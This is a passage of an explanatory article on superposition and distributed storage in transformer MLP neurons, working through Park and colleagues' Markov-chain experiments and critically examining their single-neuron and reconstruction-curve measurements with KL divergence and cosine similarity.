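# Superposition and distributed storage in MLP neurons: how the number of neurons per transition grows with the task

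## What are transitions, neurons and distributed representations?

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their codes overlap. A trained network might store each item it has memorised in a single neuron, or in a pattern spread over many neurons, as in superposition. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used a small, controlled setting to train transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from random processes called Markov chains. The more chains the training data contained, the more neurons the researchers had to add together to rebuild one row of one chain's probability table, which they likened to superposition.

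### Chains and transitions

A Markov chain is a process that moves step by step among a fixed set of states, with the probabilities of the next state depending only on the current one. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* illustrates this with the weather in the Land of Oz. A nice day is always followed by rain or snow, with equal probability. After a day of rain or snow, the same weather has a 1/2 chance of repeating, and the other two kinds of weather each have a 1/4 chance.

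| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The whole square is the chain's transition matrix. From here on, a transition means one row of that matrix, which gives the probability of every next state given the current state. (Textbooks call a single entry a "transition probability.") The row is the natural unit for a network that predicts the next state, because it is the complete correct answer given today's weather.

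A chain with C states has C rows, so N chains hold N × C transitions. Park and colleagues used chains of 10 states and varied N from 4 to 2,048, for a total of 40 to 20,480 transitions. They drew the rows at random, so knowing one row doesn't help predict another, and a network that reproduces them from memory has to store them all.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers that pass information through a running sum. An embedding first turns each token of the input (a word or, for Markov chains, a state) into a vector. Each block then applies an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both layers compute a result from the current vector and add it back to that running sum, which is called the residual stream.

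Attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and so brings evidence about earlier states to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last block, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream, and a matrix called the unembedding converts it into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

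$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, logits of (ln 2, 0, 0) become (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the Oz forecast after a rainy day. Since each state of a Markov chain is one token, the network's prediction has the same form as a row of the transition matrix.

### The MLP as a sum over neurons

An MLP's hidden layer consists of neurons, and its output is a sum with one term for each of them:

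$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j, \qquad a_j(x) = \text{GeLU}(k_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here x is the residual stream vector that enters the layer. Training fixes the vectors $k_j$ and $v_j$ and the number $b_j$; only the activation $a_j(x)$ changes with the input. GeLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones close to zero. For example, GeLU(2) is about 1.95 and GeLU(−2) is about −0.05. Many implementations also add a constant vector to the output, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

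Each neuron in the formula can be read as a small memory. The product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when x points the same way as $k_j$, so $k_j$ detects some pattern in the input. When the pattern is present, the neuron adds a multiple of $v_j$ to the residual stream. This reading goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which calls $k_j$ a key and $v_j$ a value. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already pointed out that the formula is formally similar to an older design, the key-value memory network. Geva and colleagues then asked what a trained language model stores in these memories.

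They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and retrieved the 25 passages that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the thirteenth layer, for example, responded to passages that break off in the middle of a range of times.

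Geva and colleagues multiplied each value $v_j$ by the model's output embedding and applied a softmax, which yields a probability distribution over next words. They then checked whether the most probable word matched the word that actually came next in the passage that activated the key most. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the rate of agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, against 0.0004% for random guessing. The test is strict, with a single passage per neuron, but the result supports the key-value reading as a tendency of upper layers and hardly as a description of every neuron in them. Park and colleagues convert values in much the same way, except that they apply the final normalisation first, and call the resulting distribution the neuron output.

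Neurons combine before the softmax, so their joint prediction generally differs from the average of their separate predictions. For example, if one neuron contributes logits of (ln 2, 0, 0) and another (0, 0, ln 2), then, ignoring normalisation, they would predict (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) alone. Together they give (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), whereas the average is (0.375, 0.25, 0.375). Adding logits multiplies probabilities, and the joint prediction can be one that no neuron makes alone. Geva and colleagues found that in at least about 68% of 4,000 test passages, a layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. Among the exceptions, 60% involved very common words such as "the" or "of", and Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may keep very frequent patterns in individual neurons.

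### Comparing two distributions

To say whether a neuron output matches a transition, one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of P from Q is

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they become more different. With the snow row of the Oz table as P and the rain row as Q, the sum is ¼ ln ½ + ¼ ln 1 + ½ ln 2, or about 0.17. The order of P and Q matters. With the nice row as P and the rain row as Q, the divergence is about 0.35, but swapping them makes it infinite, because an outcome that follows rain a quarter of the time has probability zero in the nice row.

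Cosine similarity treats the distributions as arrows and measures the angle between them. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For vectors without negative entries, it runs from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). The dot product of the rain and snow rows is 5/16, and each has a squared length of 6/16, so their cosine similarity is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The two measures can disagree. By cosine similarity, the nice row is closer to the rain row (0.87) than the snow row is, but by KL divergence from the rain row it is farther away. Cosine similarity also gives high scores to vague predictions. For example, a forecast of one third for each kind of weather scores 0.94 against the rain row.

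### Local and distributed codes

Now suppose that a layer has four neurons and must represent four items. It might do so in either of these ways, where 1 means that a neuron is on:

| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| B | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 |
| C | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| D | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 |

In a local representation, one neuron represents one item, while in a distributed representation, several neurons represent an item together. Here, each of the four items turns on three of the four neurons, so each neuron is active for three items. No active neuron identifies an item by itself, but the four activations together do. For example, the sum of the four activations divided by three, minus the activation of the first neuron, is 1 for A and 0 for B, C and D.

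The neurons of the distributed code are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts, where intervening on its activation also affects the behaviour associated with each. Such neurons are common in language models, but they are not reliable evidence of superposition, though many researchers take them as a sign of it. In the example, the neurons are polysemantic even though there are enough of them to give each of the four items its own neuron. Barez and colleagues give the same warning and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were enough neurons for all the features.

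With a fifth item, the codes can no longer all be independent, because the space has only four dimensions. No set of weighted sums of the activations can then pick out each item without error. One item's code will produce a false signal in the readout of another, which is called interference. High-dimensional spaces contain far more almost-perpendicular directions than dimensions. The superposition hypothesis, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes it, is that networks use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, with a little interference. Researchers have studied this tradeoff in toy models.

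Superposition is therefore one kind of distributed representation among several. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes it from composition, using examples from the neuroscientist Thorpe. Suppose there are sixteen objects, in four shapes and four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code uses eight, one for each shape and one for each colour, and turns on two of them for a red square. Four neurons are enough if each object gets its own four-digit binary number, which is the most extreme form of superposition. The compositional code spreads every object over two neurons, but each neuron keeps a single clear meaning, and a later layer can select everything red, which it generally cannot do with the binary code. Olah also mentions a trivial case, in which a local code looks distributed only because it is viewed along rotated axes.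 The four-item code in the table is similar, since re-mixing its axes gives back the local code, though the re-mixing is not a pure rotation.

A transition is also a pair, made up of a chain and a current state, and a network could use composition to identify which transition it needs. But it could not build the answer by adding one set of logits for the chain to another for the state, because rows drawn at random do not split into two such parts.

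### Layer width and participating neurons

Counting neurons makes sense inside an MLP because the activation function acts on each one separately. As Barez and colleagues explain, this makes the individual axes of the hidden layer meaningful in a way that those of the residual stream are not. "The number of neurons needed" can mean either the layer width, which is how many neurons the layer must have in total to store everything, or the number of participating neurons, which is how many contribute to producing a given transition.

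These numbers can change in opposite directions. For the sixteen objects, the local code has a width of sixteen and uses one neuron per object, while the binary code has a width of four and uses up to four neurons per object. In the language model that Geva and colleagues examined, each layer was 4,096 neurons wide, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. The number of active neurons only roughly indicates how many participate, because an active neuron may add a vector that raises all the logits equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. With GeLU, activations are rarely exactly zero, so any count of active neurons also depends on a threshold.

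Park and colleagues use both senses within a few lines. They argue that a network that did not combine neurons would need a number of neurons proportional to N, which is a claim about width. Their evidence is that rebuilding one transition takes more neurons when N is larger, which is a finding about participation in a layer whose width stayed at 256. With 4 chains there are 40 transitions, and each could have six neurons to itself. With 64 chains there are 640 transitions, or two and a half for every neuron, and with 2,048 chains there are 80 for every neuron. A strictly local code is therefore possible at N = 4 but not at N = 64. These ratios don't determine how many neurons take part in one transition, because even at N = 4 a network could spread a single transition over dozens of neurons.

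## Can a single neuron store a transition?

Park and colleagues tested whether a trained network stores transitions in individual neurons by decoding the neurons of the last MLP layer one at a time and comparing the results with the rows of the training chains. This comparison makes sense only if the network has stored those rows, and it may not have, because a long enough sequence already contains the information needed to continue it.

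### The training task

For each N (always a power of two), Park and colleagues drew every row of the training chains from a flat Dirichlet distribution, in which all lists of ten probabilities that sum to one are equally likely. The largest probability in such a row averages about 0.29, and the smallest averages 0.01.

Each training sequence consists of 512 states generated by one of the N chains. The first state is drawn from the chain's stationary distribution, which gives the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run. Some chains were picked more often than others because the probability of picking each one was itself random, but this had no interesting effect on the results. The sequence has no label, so the states are the only evidence of which chain produced them.

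The network was a two-layer transformer with an embedding dimension of 64 and 256 neurons in each MLP. Training took about 108,000 steps, each on 128 newly generated sequences, for a total of almost 14 million. Sequences almost never repeated, so memorising them would have been useless. The chains that generated them were reused, however, and even at N = 2,048 each chain produced about 6,700 sequences on average.

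### Four ways to predict the next state

A network can exploit this repetition through retrieval, identifying the training chain that generated the sequence and predicting with that chain's stored row. It can instead use inference, which ignores the training chains and predicts from counts in the sequence. Both methods can use either single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four algorithms.

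Retrieval is an application of Bayes' rule. If the sequence so far is $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and the current state is $x_t = i$, the predicted probability of moving to state j is

$$\hat p(j \mid i) = \frac{\sum_n p_n L_n \, T_n(i,j)}{\sum_n p_n L_n}$$

where $T_n(i,j)$ is the probability that chain n moves from i to j, $p_n$ is how often chain n occurs in training, and $L_n$ measures how well chain n explains the sequence. The two versions of retrieval differ only in $L_n$:

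$$L_n^{\text{single}} = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi_n(x_s), \qquad L_n^{\text{pair}} = \pi_n(x_1)\prod_{s=2}^{t} T_n(x_{s-1}, x_s)$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the stationary distribution of chain n. Single-state retrieval ignores the order of the states when it identifies the chain, but it still looks up the row for the current state. The prediction blends the rows of several chains after a short sequence. As the sequence grows, one chain usually comes to explain the data far better than the others, and the prediction becomes almost exactly that chain's row.

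Single-state inference predicts each state with its share of the sequence so far, whatever the current state is. For pair inference, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give the rule

$$\hat p(j \mid i) = \frac{m_{ij} + 1}{n_i + 10}$$

where $m_{ij}$ counts how often state j has followed state i in the sequence, and $n_i$ counts how often any state has followed i. Adding 1 to each of the ten counts is the exact Bayesian correction for rows from a flat Dirichlet distribution, and it keeps transitions that have not yet occurred from getting probability zero.

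A small example shows how the four differ. Suppose training used two equally common chains, the Land of Oz and one in which all three kinds of weather are equally likely every day. The weather over the last six days was rain, rain, rain, snow, snow and snow.

| Algorithm | Evidence from the sequence | Source of the forecast | Chance of snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state retrieval | Three days of rain, three of snow | Stored snow rows, with a weight of 0.75 on Oz | 0.46 |
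| Pair retrieval | The five day-to-day changes, plus the first day | Stored snow rows, with a weight of 0.82 on Oz | 0.47 |
| Single-state inference | Three snowy days out of six | The sequence | 0.50 |
| Pair inference | Snow followed snow both times | The sequence | 0.60 |

Only retrieval requires the network to keep the rows in its weights. Storing them lets the network predict well after seeing fewer states. Gibson and colleagues calculated how ideal versions of the algorithms perform with 128 training chains. Pair retrieval comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, whereas pair inference needs about 10,000 to perform comparably. In sequences of 512 states, a network that has stored the chains therefore predicts better on training data. On a chain outside the training set, retrieval tends to produce another chain's row, and pair inference works much better.

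### Which algorithm the trained network uses

Park and colleagues told the algorithms apart by their predictions. Shuffling the states of a sequence destroyed the information in the pairs but kept the single-state counts, so only a network that used pairs became much worse. To detect retrieval, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether the matrix it predicted was closer to the training matrices than to an equal number of newly drawn ones. They also fitted the network's predictions with a weighted average of the four algorithms. The fit was almost perfect, and four arbitrary predictors added to the mixture received weights close to zero.

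At the end of training, the networks with 4 and 64 chains used pair retrieval, and the one with 2,048 chains used pair inference. All three began with single-state inference. The N = 4 network then moved to single-state retrieval and later to pair retrieval. The N = 64 network switched abruptly to pair inference after several hundred steps, but from about step 1,000 pair retrieval slowly replaced pair inference, and predictions for new chains got worse again. The N = 2,048 network made the same abrupt switch and kept using pair inference.

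*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* had already described the first part of this sequence. It reports that when each example comes from a chain drawn from a broad distribution, transformers first predict uniformly, then use single-state counts, and then switch rapidly to pair counts. The later return to stored information is an instance of the transience of in-context learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the final strategy is a hybrid of learning in the weights and learning from context. Pair retrieval fits that description, since the rows come from the weights and the context selects among them.

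The result for N = 2,048 may depend on when training stopped. Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four phases in a network of the same size, with somewhat different training settings, and found two thresholds. Pair inference appears at some point in training above about 94 chains, but by their extrapolation it lasts indefinitely only above roughly 7,000. A network with 2,048 chains falls between the two and would probably switch to retrieval if trained long enough. The network that Park and colleagues examined had not switched, so it had little need to store the individual rows in its neurons.

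### Reading a row off a single neuron

The test starts from the neuron outputs, which are the next-state distributions that Park and colleagues obtained by decoding each neuron's output vector on its own. The final normalisation removes differences in vector length, so a neuron output does not depend on how strongly the neuron fires and can be calculated without an input sequence.

They then compared each of the ten rows of a training chain's transition matrix with the 256 neuron outputs and kept the neuron with the smallest KL divergence for that row. Together, the selected outputs give a reconstruction of the matrix. Different rows can come from different neurons, and one neuron can supply several rows.

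To score the method, they averaged the smallest divergence for each row over 100 randomly chosen rows. They did the same for rows of chains that the network had never seen, and for a randomly initialised network. The table gives the averages in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and the difference between unseen and seen rows.

| Network | Seen chains | Unseen chains | Unseen minus seen |
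|---|---|---|---|
| Random, untrained | 0.34 | n/a | n/a |
| Trained, N = 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Trained, N = 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Trained, N = 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The plotted matrices show the same trend as the column for seen chains. At N = 64, the large entries are mostly the right ones, but their values are inaccurate, whereas at N = 4 the reconstruction looks much like the original. At N = 2,048, the probabilities are almost uniform and barely show the structure of the original.

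### How close is a close match?

A divergence of 0.09 means little without something to compare it with. One natural reference is the uniform distribution, which gives every state a probability of one tenth and contains no information about any row. For a row P and the uniform distribution U,

$$KL(P\,\|\,U) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{1/10} = \ln 10 - H(P), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

The quantity H(P) is the entropy of the row. In a flat Dirichlet row with ten entries, each entry has the probability density $9(1-x)^8$, so the expected entropy is

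$$E[H] = 10\int_0^1 (-x \ln x)\, 9(1-x)^8\, dx = \int_0^1 (-\ln x)\, 90x(1-x)^8\, dx$$

The function $90x(1-x)^8$ is also the density of the second-smallest of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The average of −ln x for that number is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 1.929. Subtracting this from ln 10, about 2.303, leaves an expected divergence of about 0.37 nats.

The expected divergence is 0.37 nats with the true row first. With the uniform distribution first, it is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) − ln 10, or about 0.53 nats. Park and colleagues do not specify which order they used for the neurons. Elsewhere they put the network's prediction first when they measure its accuracy, and the training matrix first when they test for retrieval. The reference point is therefore either 0.37 or 0.53, and all the trained networks do better than both.

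The untrained network, at 0.34, is closer to this reference than any trained network, as expected from its starting weights. The final normalisation gives every output vector a length of about 8, and the unembedding weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. The logits of a typical neuron therefore vary by only about 0.16, and most of its ten probabilities lie between 8% and 12%. Beating an untrained network thus shows that training has made the neuron outputs more varied, but not that they contain the training chains.

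Varied outputs alone are enough for a decent score, because the method compares 256 candidates with the target row and keeps the closest. Two unrelated rows from the flat Dirichlet distribution have an average divergence of 0.9 nats. For the closest of 256 unrelated rows, an approximate calculation gives an average of only 0.15 nats. A layer of random but varied neurons would therefore appear to store a fairly close match to almost any row.

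Park and colleagues controlled for this by drawing 256 random vectors from the flat Dirichlet distribution, one for each neuron, and matching them to the training rows in the same way. At N = 2,048, they report that the neurons resemble the training transitions less than the random vectors do. This agrees with the approximate figure for random vectors, since the neurons' score of 0.17 is slightly worse than 0.15. For seen chains, the scores are better than random vectors would achieve at N = 64 and far better at N = 4.

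### The evidence for memorisation

The rows of unseen chains are a stricter control than the random vectors, because the candidates are the same 256 trained neurons as for the seen rows. Seen and unseen rows come from the same distribution, and the selection effect helps both equally. Apart from sampling error, any better fit to the seen rows must come from training on them, so the difference between the two columns measures memorisation.

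The network with 64 chains scores almost as well on seen chains as the one with 4 (0.11 against 0.09), but its gap between seen and unseen chains is only a quarter as large (0.02 against 0.08). Most of the good score at N = 64 seems to come from neurons whose outputs cover the space of possible rows fairly evenly, so that any row has a near neighbour among them. At N = 4, the neurons fit unseen rows worse (0.17 against 0.13), as one would expect if their outputs cluster around the 40 rows that the network needs.

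The table doesn't include sampling error, which affects how reliable the two smaller differences are. If the best-match divergence varies from row to row with a standard deviation of about 0.07, the difference between two averages over 100 rows has a standard error of about 0.01. With a standard error of that size, the 0.08 difference is clear, 0.02 is suggestive and 0.01 could easily be chance. Two averages that differ by 0.01 after rounding could also have been nearly equal before it. At N = 4 there are only 40 rows to sample from, so the 100 draws would include almost all of them, many more than once.

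Park and colleagues also report a second set of divergences, which they describe as comparing the stationary distributions of the original and reconstructed chains. On this measure, the difference between unseen and seen chains at N = 2,048 is larger (0.22 against 0.17), but the figures are hard to interpret. The stationary distribution of a random ten-state chain is typically only about 0.04 nats from uniform, so an untrained network, whose reconstructions are nearly uniform, should score about 0.04. The reported value is 0.30. The row-by-row scores are therefore a safer basis for conclusions.

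The single-neuron test supports storage in individual neurons at N = 4, but only weakly at N = 64 and essentially not at all at N = 2,048. The network with 64 chains uses retrieval, so it must hold information about its training rows somewhere. Its poor single-neuron match suggests that this information is spread across neurons or stored in a form the test misses. The network with 2,048 chains uses inference and may hardly have stored the rows at all, which would explain its poor match without any need for distributed storage.

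### How the match changes during training

Park and colleagues repeated the test at every saved checkpoint, again with 100 seen rows, 100 unseen rows and the random vectors. At N = 4, the curves for seen and unseen rows separate substantially once the network enters the pair-retrieval phase. At N = 64, the same pattern partly appears. At N = 2,048, where pair retrieval never takes over, the neurons do not come to match the training rows this way.

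The timing allows a comparison within one network. Between N = 4 and N = 64, both the algorithm's history and the number of rows change, so it is difficult to tell which matters. During a single run, the algorithm changes while the layer keeps its 256 neurons and the target rows stay the same. In the runs where in-context learning is transient, Park and colleagues found neurons that encode specific transitions during the pair-retrieval phase but not during the earlier pair-inference phase. This connects the single-neuron match to retrieval much more directly than the final scores do.

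An experiment with MLP width supports the same conclusion. When Park and colleagues reduced each MLP from 256 neurons to 16, retrieval became weaker and pair inference appeared with as few as 32 chains. When they increased the width to 1,024, the network with 64 chains never showed pair inference. This would be expected if the MLPs hold the memorised chains, but the experiment changed both layers, so it does not isolate the effect of the last one.

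Neither experiment shows that the network uses the best-matching neuron to predict the row it matches. The test uses the target row to select a neuron, whereas in the network, activations determine which neurons contribute to a prediction, and the matching neuron may be inactive when its row is needed. Establishing that the network uses this neuron would require switching it off and checking whether only the corresponding prediction gets worse.

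At N = 4, the best neuron is still 0.09 nats from the true row on average, while ideal pair retrieval recovers the row almost exactly once the sequence is long enough to identify the chain. If the network comes close to that ideal, something else in the residual stream must correct the neuron's output. The most obvious candidates are other neurons in the same layer.

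## How do you measure how many neurons carry one transition?

Park and colleagues added up the neurons of the last MLP layer, starting with the most active, and compared the running total with the true row.

### The reconstruction curve

For one transition, the procedure is as follows.

1. Feed the network a sequence from one of its training chains and record the GeLU activations of the 256 neurons in the last MLP layer.
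2. Sort the neurons from most to least active.
3. Take the first r neurons, multiply each neuron output by that neuron's activation, and add the results.
4. Compare the sum with the true row for the current state.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every r and plot the similarity against r.

If $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the sorted activations and $q_{(1)}, q_{(2)}, \dots$ the neuron outputs in the same order, the combination of the first r neurons is

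$$\hat q_r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{r} a_{(j)}\, q_{(j)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} a_{(j)}}$$

The denominator turns the weighted sum back into a probability distribution. Park and colleagues do not mention this step. KL divergence needs it, but cosine similarity is the same either way because it doesn't depend on vector length.

The plot from step 5 is the reconstruction curve. To get a single number from it, choose a threshold t and take the smallest r at which the similarity S to the true row P reaches t:

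$$r^*(t) = \min\{\, r : S(\hat q_r, P) \ge t \,\}$$

If one neuron stores the whole transition and is also the most active, r* is 1 at every threshold.

Park and colleagues plot the sorted activations, normalised by their maximum, in one panel. With few chains, activity is concentrated in a small number of neurons. It spreads out as N rises, and is broadest at N = 2,048. Networks that use pair retrieval have far fewer active neurons than those that use pair inference. A second panel plots the reconstruction curves, which show that rebuilding the true row takes more neurons when N is larger. The curves come without neuron counts, so they can be used to rank the networks but not to calculate how fast the number of neurons per transition grows with N.

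The activations in the first panel are the weights in the second, so the two panels are not independent evidence. If each neuron is half as active as the one before it, the first five hold 97% of the total weight, and the curve must level off after the first few neurons, whether or not it has come near the true row. If all 256 neurons are equally active, the first five hold only 2%, and the curve can keep changing as many more neurons are added.

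The published description of step 2 also fits two different methods. One sorts the neurons separately for each sequence, and the other averages their activations over many sequences and sorts once. Only the first measures how many neurons take part in a single transition. For example, a perfectly local code at N = 4 has one neuron for each of the 40 transitions. Sorting sequence by sequence gives one active neuron each time, while averaging over all transitions first gives 40. At N = 16, averaging gives 160, although the code is just as local.

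### A worked example

Suppose the true row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). One network has a single active neuron with exactly that output. Another has four equally active neurons:

- A: (0.9, 0.1, 0)
- B: (0.9, 0, 0.1)
- C: (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)
- D: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)

The average of the four is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Adding them in alphabetical order gives this curve, with the KL divergence taken from the target to the combination:

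| r | Combined output | Cosine similarity | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10, 0) | 0.977 | infinite |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.972 | 0.171 |
| 3 | (0.77, 0.17, 0.07) | 0.997 | 0.013 |
| 4 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 1 | 0 |

With a cosine threshold of 0.95, r* is 1 for both networks, so the measure does not distinguish a local code from one spread over four neurons. For the second network, r* rises to 3 at a threshold of 0.99 and 4 at 0.999. Under KL divergence, by contrast, neuron A alone is infinitely far from the target, because it assigns zero probability to a state that follows one time in ten. (A real neuron would have a large but finite divergence, because a softmax never returns an exact zero.) If the combination comes first in the divergence instead of the target, the same entry is only 0.16.

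The measure therefore matters a good deal, and Park and colleagues describe theirs only as "similarity". They used KL divergence to match single neurons to rows, but they may have used a different measure here.

The cosine curve also dips when neuron B is added to A. A threshold of 0.975 would give r* = 1, even though the cosine for the first two neurons together is below that threshold. When a curve rises and falls, using the first crossing can make r* misleadingly small. It is safer to use the smallest number of neurons after which the curve stays above the threshold.

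The order of the neurons matters even more. All four are equally active, so sorting by activation doesn't determine their order. Starting with D gives a cosine similarity of 0.949 and a divergence of 0.085, so A is the better first neuron by one measure and D by the other. A and D together average exactly to the target, as do B and C. In the order A, D, B, C, the curve reaches 1 after two neurons, falls to 0.994 after three and returns to 1 after four. The network is the same whatever the order, and all four neurons take part in its prediction. r* is the number of neurons that suffices in one particular order, which can be smaller than the number participating and larger than the smallest number that would suffice.

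### How high is a high similarity?

A cosine similarity of 0.7 sounds like partial success, but a guess that contains no information about the row does better. The dot product of any ten-state row P with the uniform distribution U is 1/10, and U has length $1/\sqrt{10}$, so

$$\cos(P, U) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\lVert P \rVert}$$

Park and colleagues drew their rows from a flat Dirichlet distribution, in which the square of each entry averages 2/110 and the squared length of a row averages 2/11. A row of that length has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{11/20}$, or about 0.74, with the uniform guess, and this is the baseline for judging a reconstruction curve.

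Two unrelated rows from the same distribution typically score only 11/20, or 0.55. That leads to an awkward consequence. Averaging many unrelated rows yields something close to uniform, so the similarity climbs from 0.55 towards 0.74 without any of the neurons having stored anything about the target. For r equally weighted, unrelated neuron outputs, the squared length of the average is about $1/10 + 9/(110r)$, which gives

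$$S_r \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.55\, r}{r + 0.82}}$$

The values are 0.55 for one neuron, 0.62 for two, 0.69 for five, 0.71 for ten and 0.74 for fifty. If activity is broad, a layer of random neurons produces a slowly rising curve that one might attribute to distributed storage. A control that runs the same procedure with the row of an unseen chain as the target would show how much higher the curve for the correct row lies. The single-neuron test had such a control, but Park and colleagues describe none for the reconstruction curves.

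Subtracting the average from both distributions before taking the cosine removes the floor, because a uniform guess then becomes the zero vector. But this version is also lenient, because it ignores the size of the differences from the average. In the worked example, neuron A scores 0.9985 even though its differences from the average are about 1.5 times the target's.

The cosine similarity also has a ceiling, which depends on the algorithm. Pair retrieval can reproduce a stored row almost exactly, but pair inference estimates the row only from counts, and a sequence of 512 states visits each of the ten states about 51 times. The estimated row then has an expected squared length of $1/10 + (9/110)(51/61)$, or 0.168, against 0.182 for the true row. The typical cosine similarity between them is the square root of the ratio of these values, about 0.96. So at N = 2,048, a threshold of 0.99 would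 usually be out of reach even with the whole network included. Using the network's own prediction as the target, instead of the true row, would separate the number of neurons that produce the prediction from its accuracy.

### Adding distributions or adding logits

Taken literally, Park and colleagues' description means that they add distributions, whereas the network combines neurons before the softmax. But "linear combinations of neuron outputs" could loosely mean summing the output vectors and then decoding the sum, and the two procedures can give very different answers.

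Averages of distributions depend only on the neurons' relative activations, whereas sums of logits also depend on the absolute level. If we replace the zeros in the example with small numbers, so that A is (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and B is (0.9, 0.01, 0.09), the average of the four neurons is still exactly the target. If we instead treat the log probabilities as logits and add them, leaving out the final normalisation, the result is about (0.80, 0.12, 0.08) when every activation is 1/4, but the first state gets 99.9% when every activation is 1.

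Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the second kind of combination as a product. Each neuron multiplies the probability of a word w by a factor (before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to one):

$$p(w) \;\to\; p(w)\, e^{\,a_j\, (e_w \cdot v_j)}$$

Here $e_w$ is the unembedding row for the word $w$. The product $e_w \cdot v_j$ is the neuron's fixed score for that word, and the activation $a_j$ scales this score for the current input.

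Adding neurons' logits multiplies their probabilities, which can sharpen a prediction in a way that averaging cannot. Averaging any number of copies of neuron D gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with a cosine similarity to the target of 0.949. Adding the logits of two copies gives about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) and raises the similarity to 0.998. If a network builds confident rows from several neurons that each make a weak prediction, a curve made from averages would make it look as though the neurons never reach the target.

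Negative activations cause a further difference. GeLU dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs. In the network, a neuron with a negative activation can still contribute by pushing the logits in the opposite direction from its output vector. In a sum of distributions, its output is subtracted, which can make some of the resulting "probabilities" negative and leave the KL divergence undefined.

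### Which neurons should come first?

Sorting by activation puts the neurons with negative activations last, however much they matter. It also ignores the length of the output vector, so a strongly active neuron with a very short vector comes before a moderately active one with a long vector. The 2022 study by Geva and colleagues ranks neurons by contribution instead:

$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_i |a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

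In GPT-2, which also uses GeLU, some neurons with negative activations were among the ten largest contributors. The ten largest were only 0.24% of a layer's neurons, but they made up about 5% of its total contribution in most layers and over 10% in some. A ranking cut off at ten would still leave out most of the layer's total contribution.

In the Markov network, the length of a neuron's output vector is only a rough guide to how much the neuron affects the prediction. The unembedding turns a vector of 64 numbers into ten logits, and adding the same amount to all ten doesn't change the prediction. So at most nine independent directions out of 64 can change the prediction directly, and the rest affect it only through the final normalisation. It would be better to rank neurons by the length of their ten-logit vectors after subtracting each vector's average.

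Even that would rank a neuron highly if it fired equally strongly for every input. Such a neuron shifts all predictions in the same way, so it carries no information about which transition is needed. Subtracting each neuron's average activation before ranking would fix this. The correction might be small with few chains, but the sorted activations don't rule out a large constant component.

The test also differs from the network in the final normalisation. Park and colleagues apply it to each neuron's output vector alone, while the network applies it to the whole residual stream, so a neuron's effect in the network depends on everything else in the stream. Geva and colleagues tested how normalising a single vector changes the reading in GPT-2, and found that on average 64.5% of a neuron's top 30 words stayed the same. For random vectors, the overlap was close to zero. This result is reassuring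 about which words a neuron promotes, but less reassuring about a reconstruction curve, because the curve uses the exact probabilities.

### What reaches the prediction without passing through these neurons

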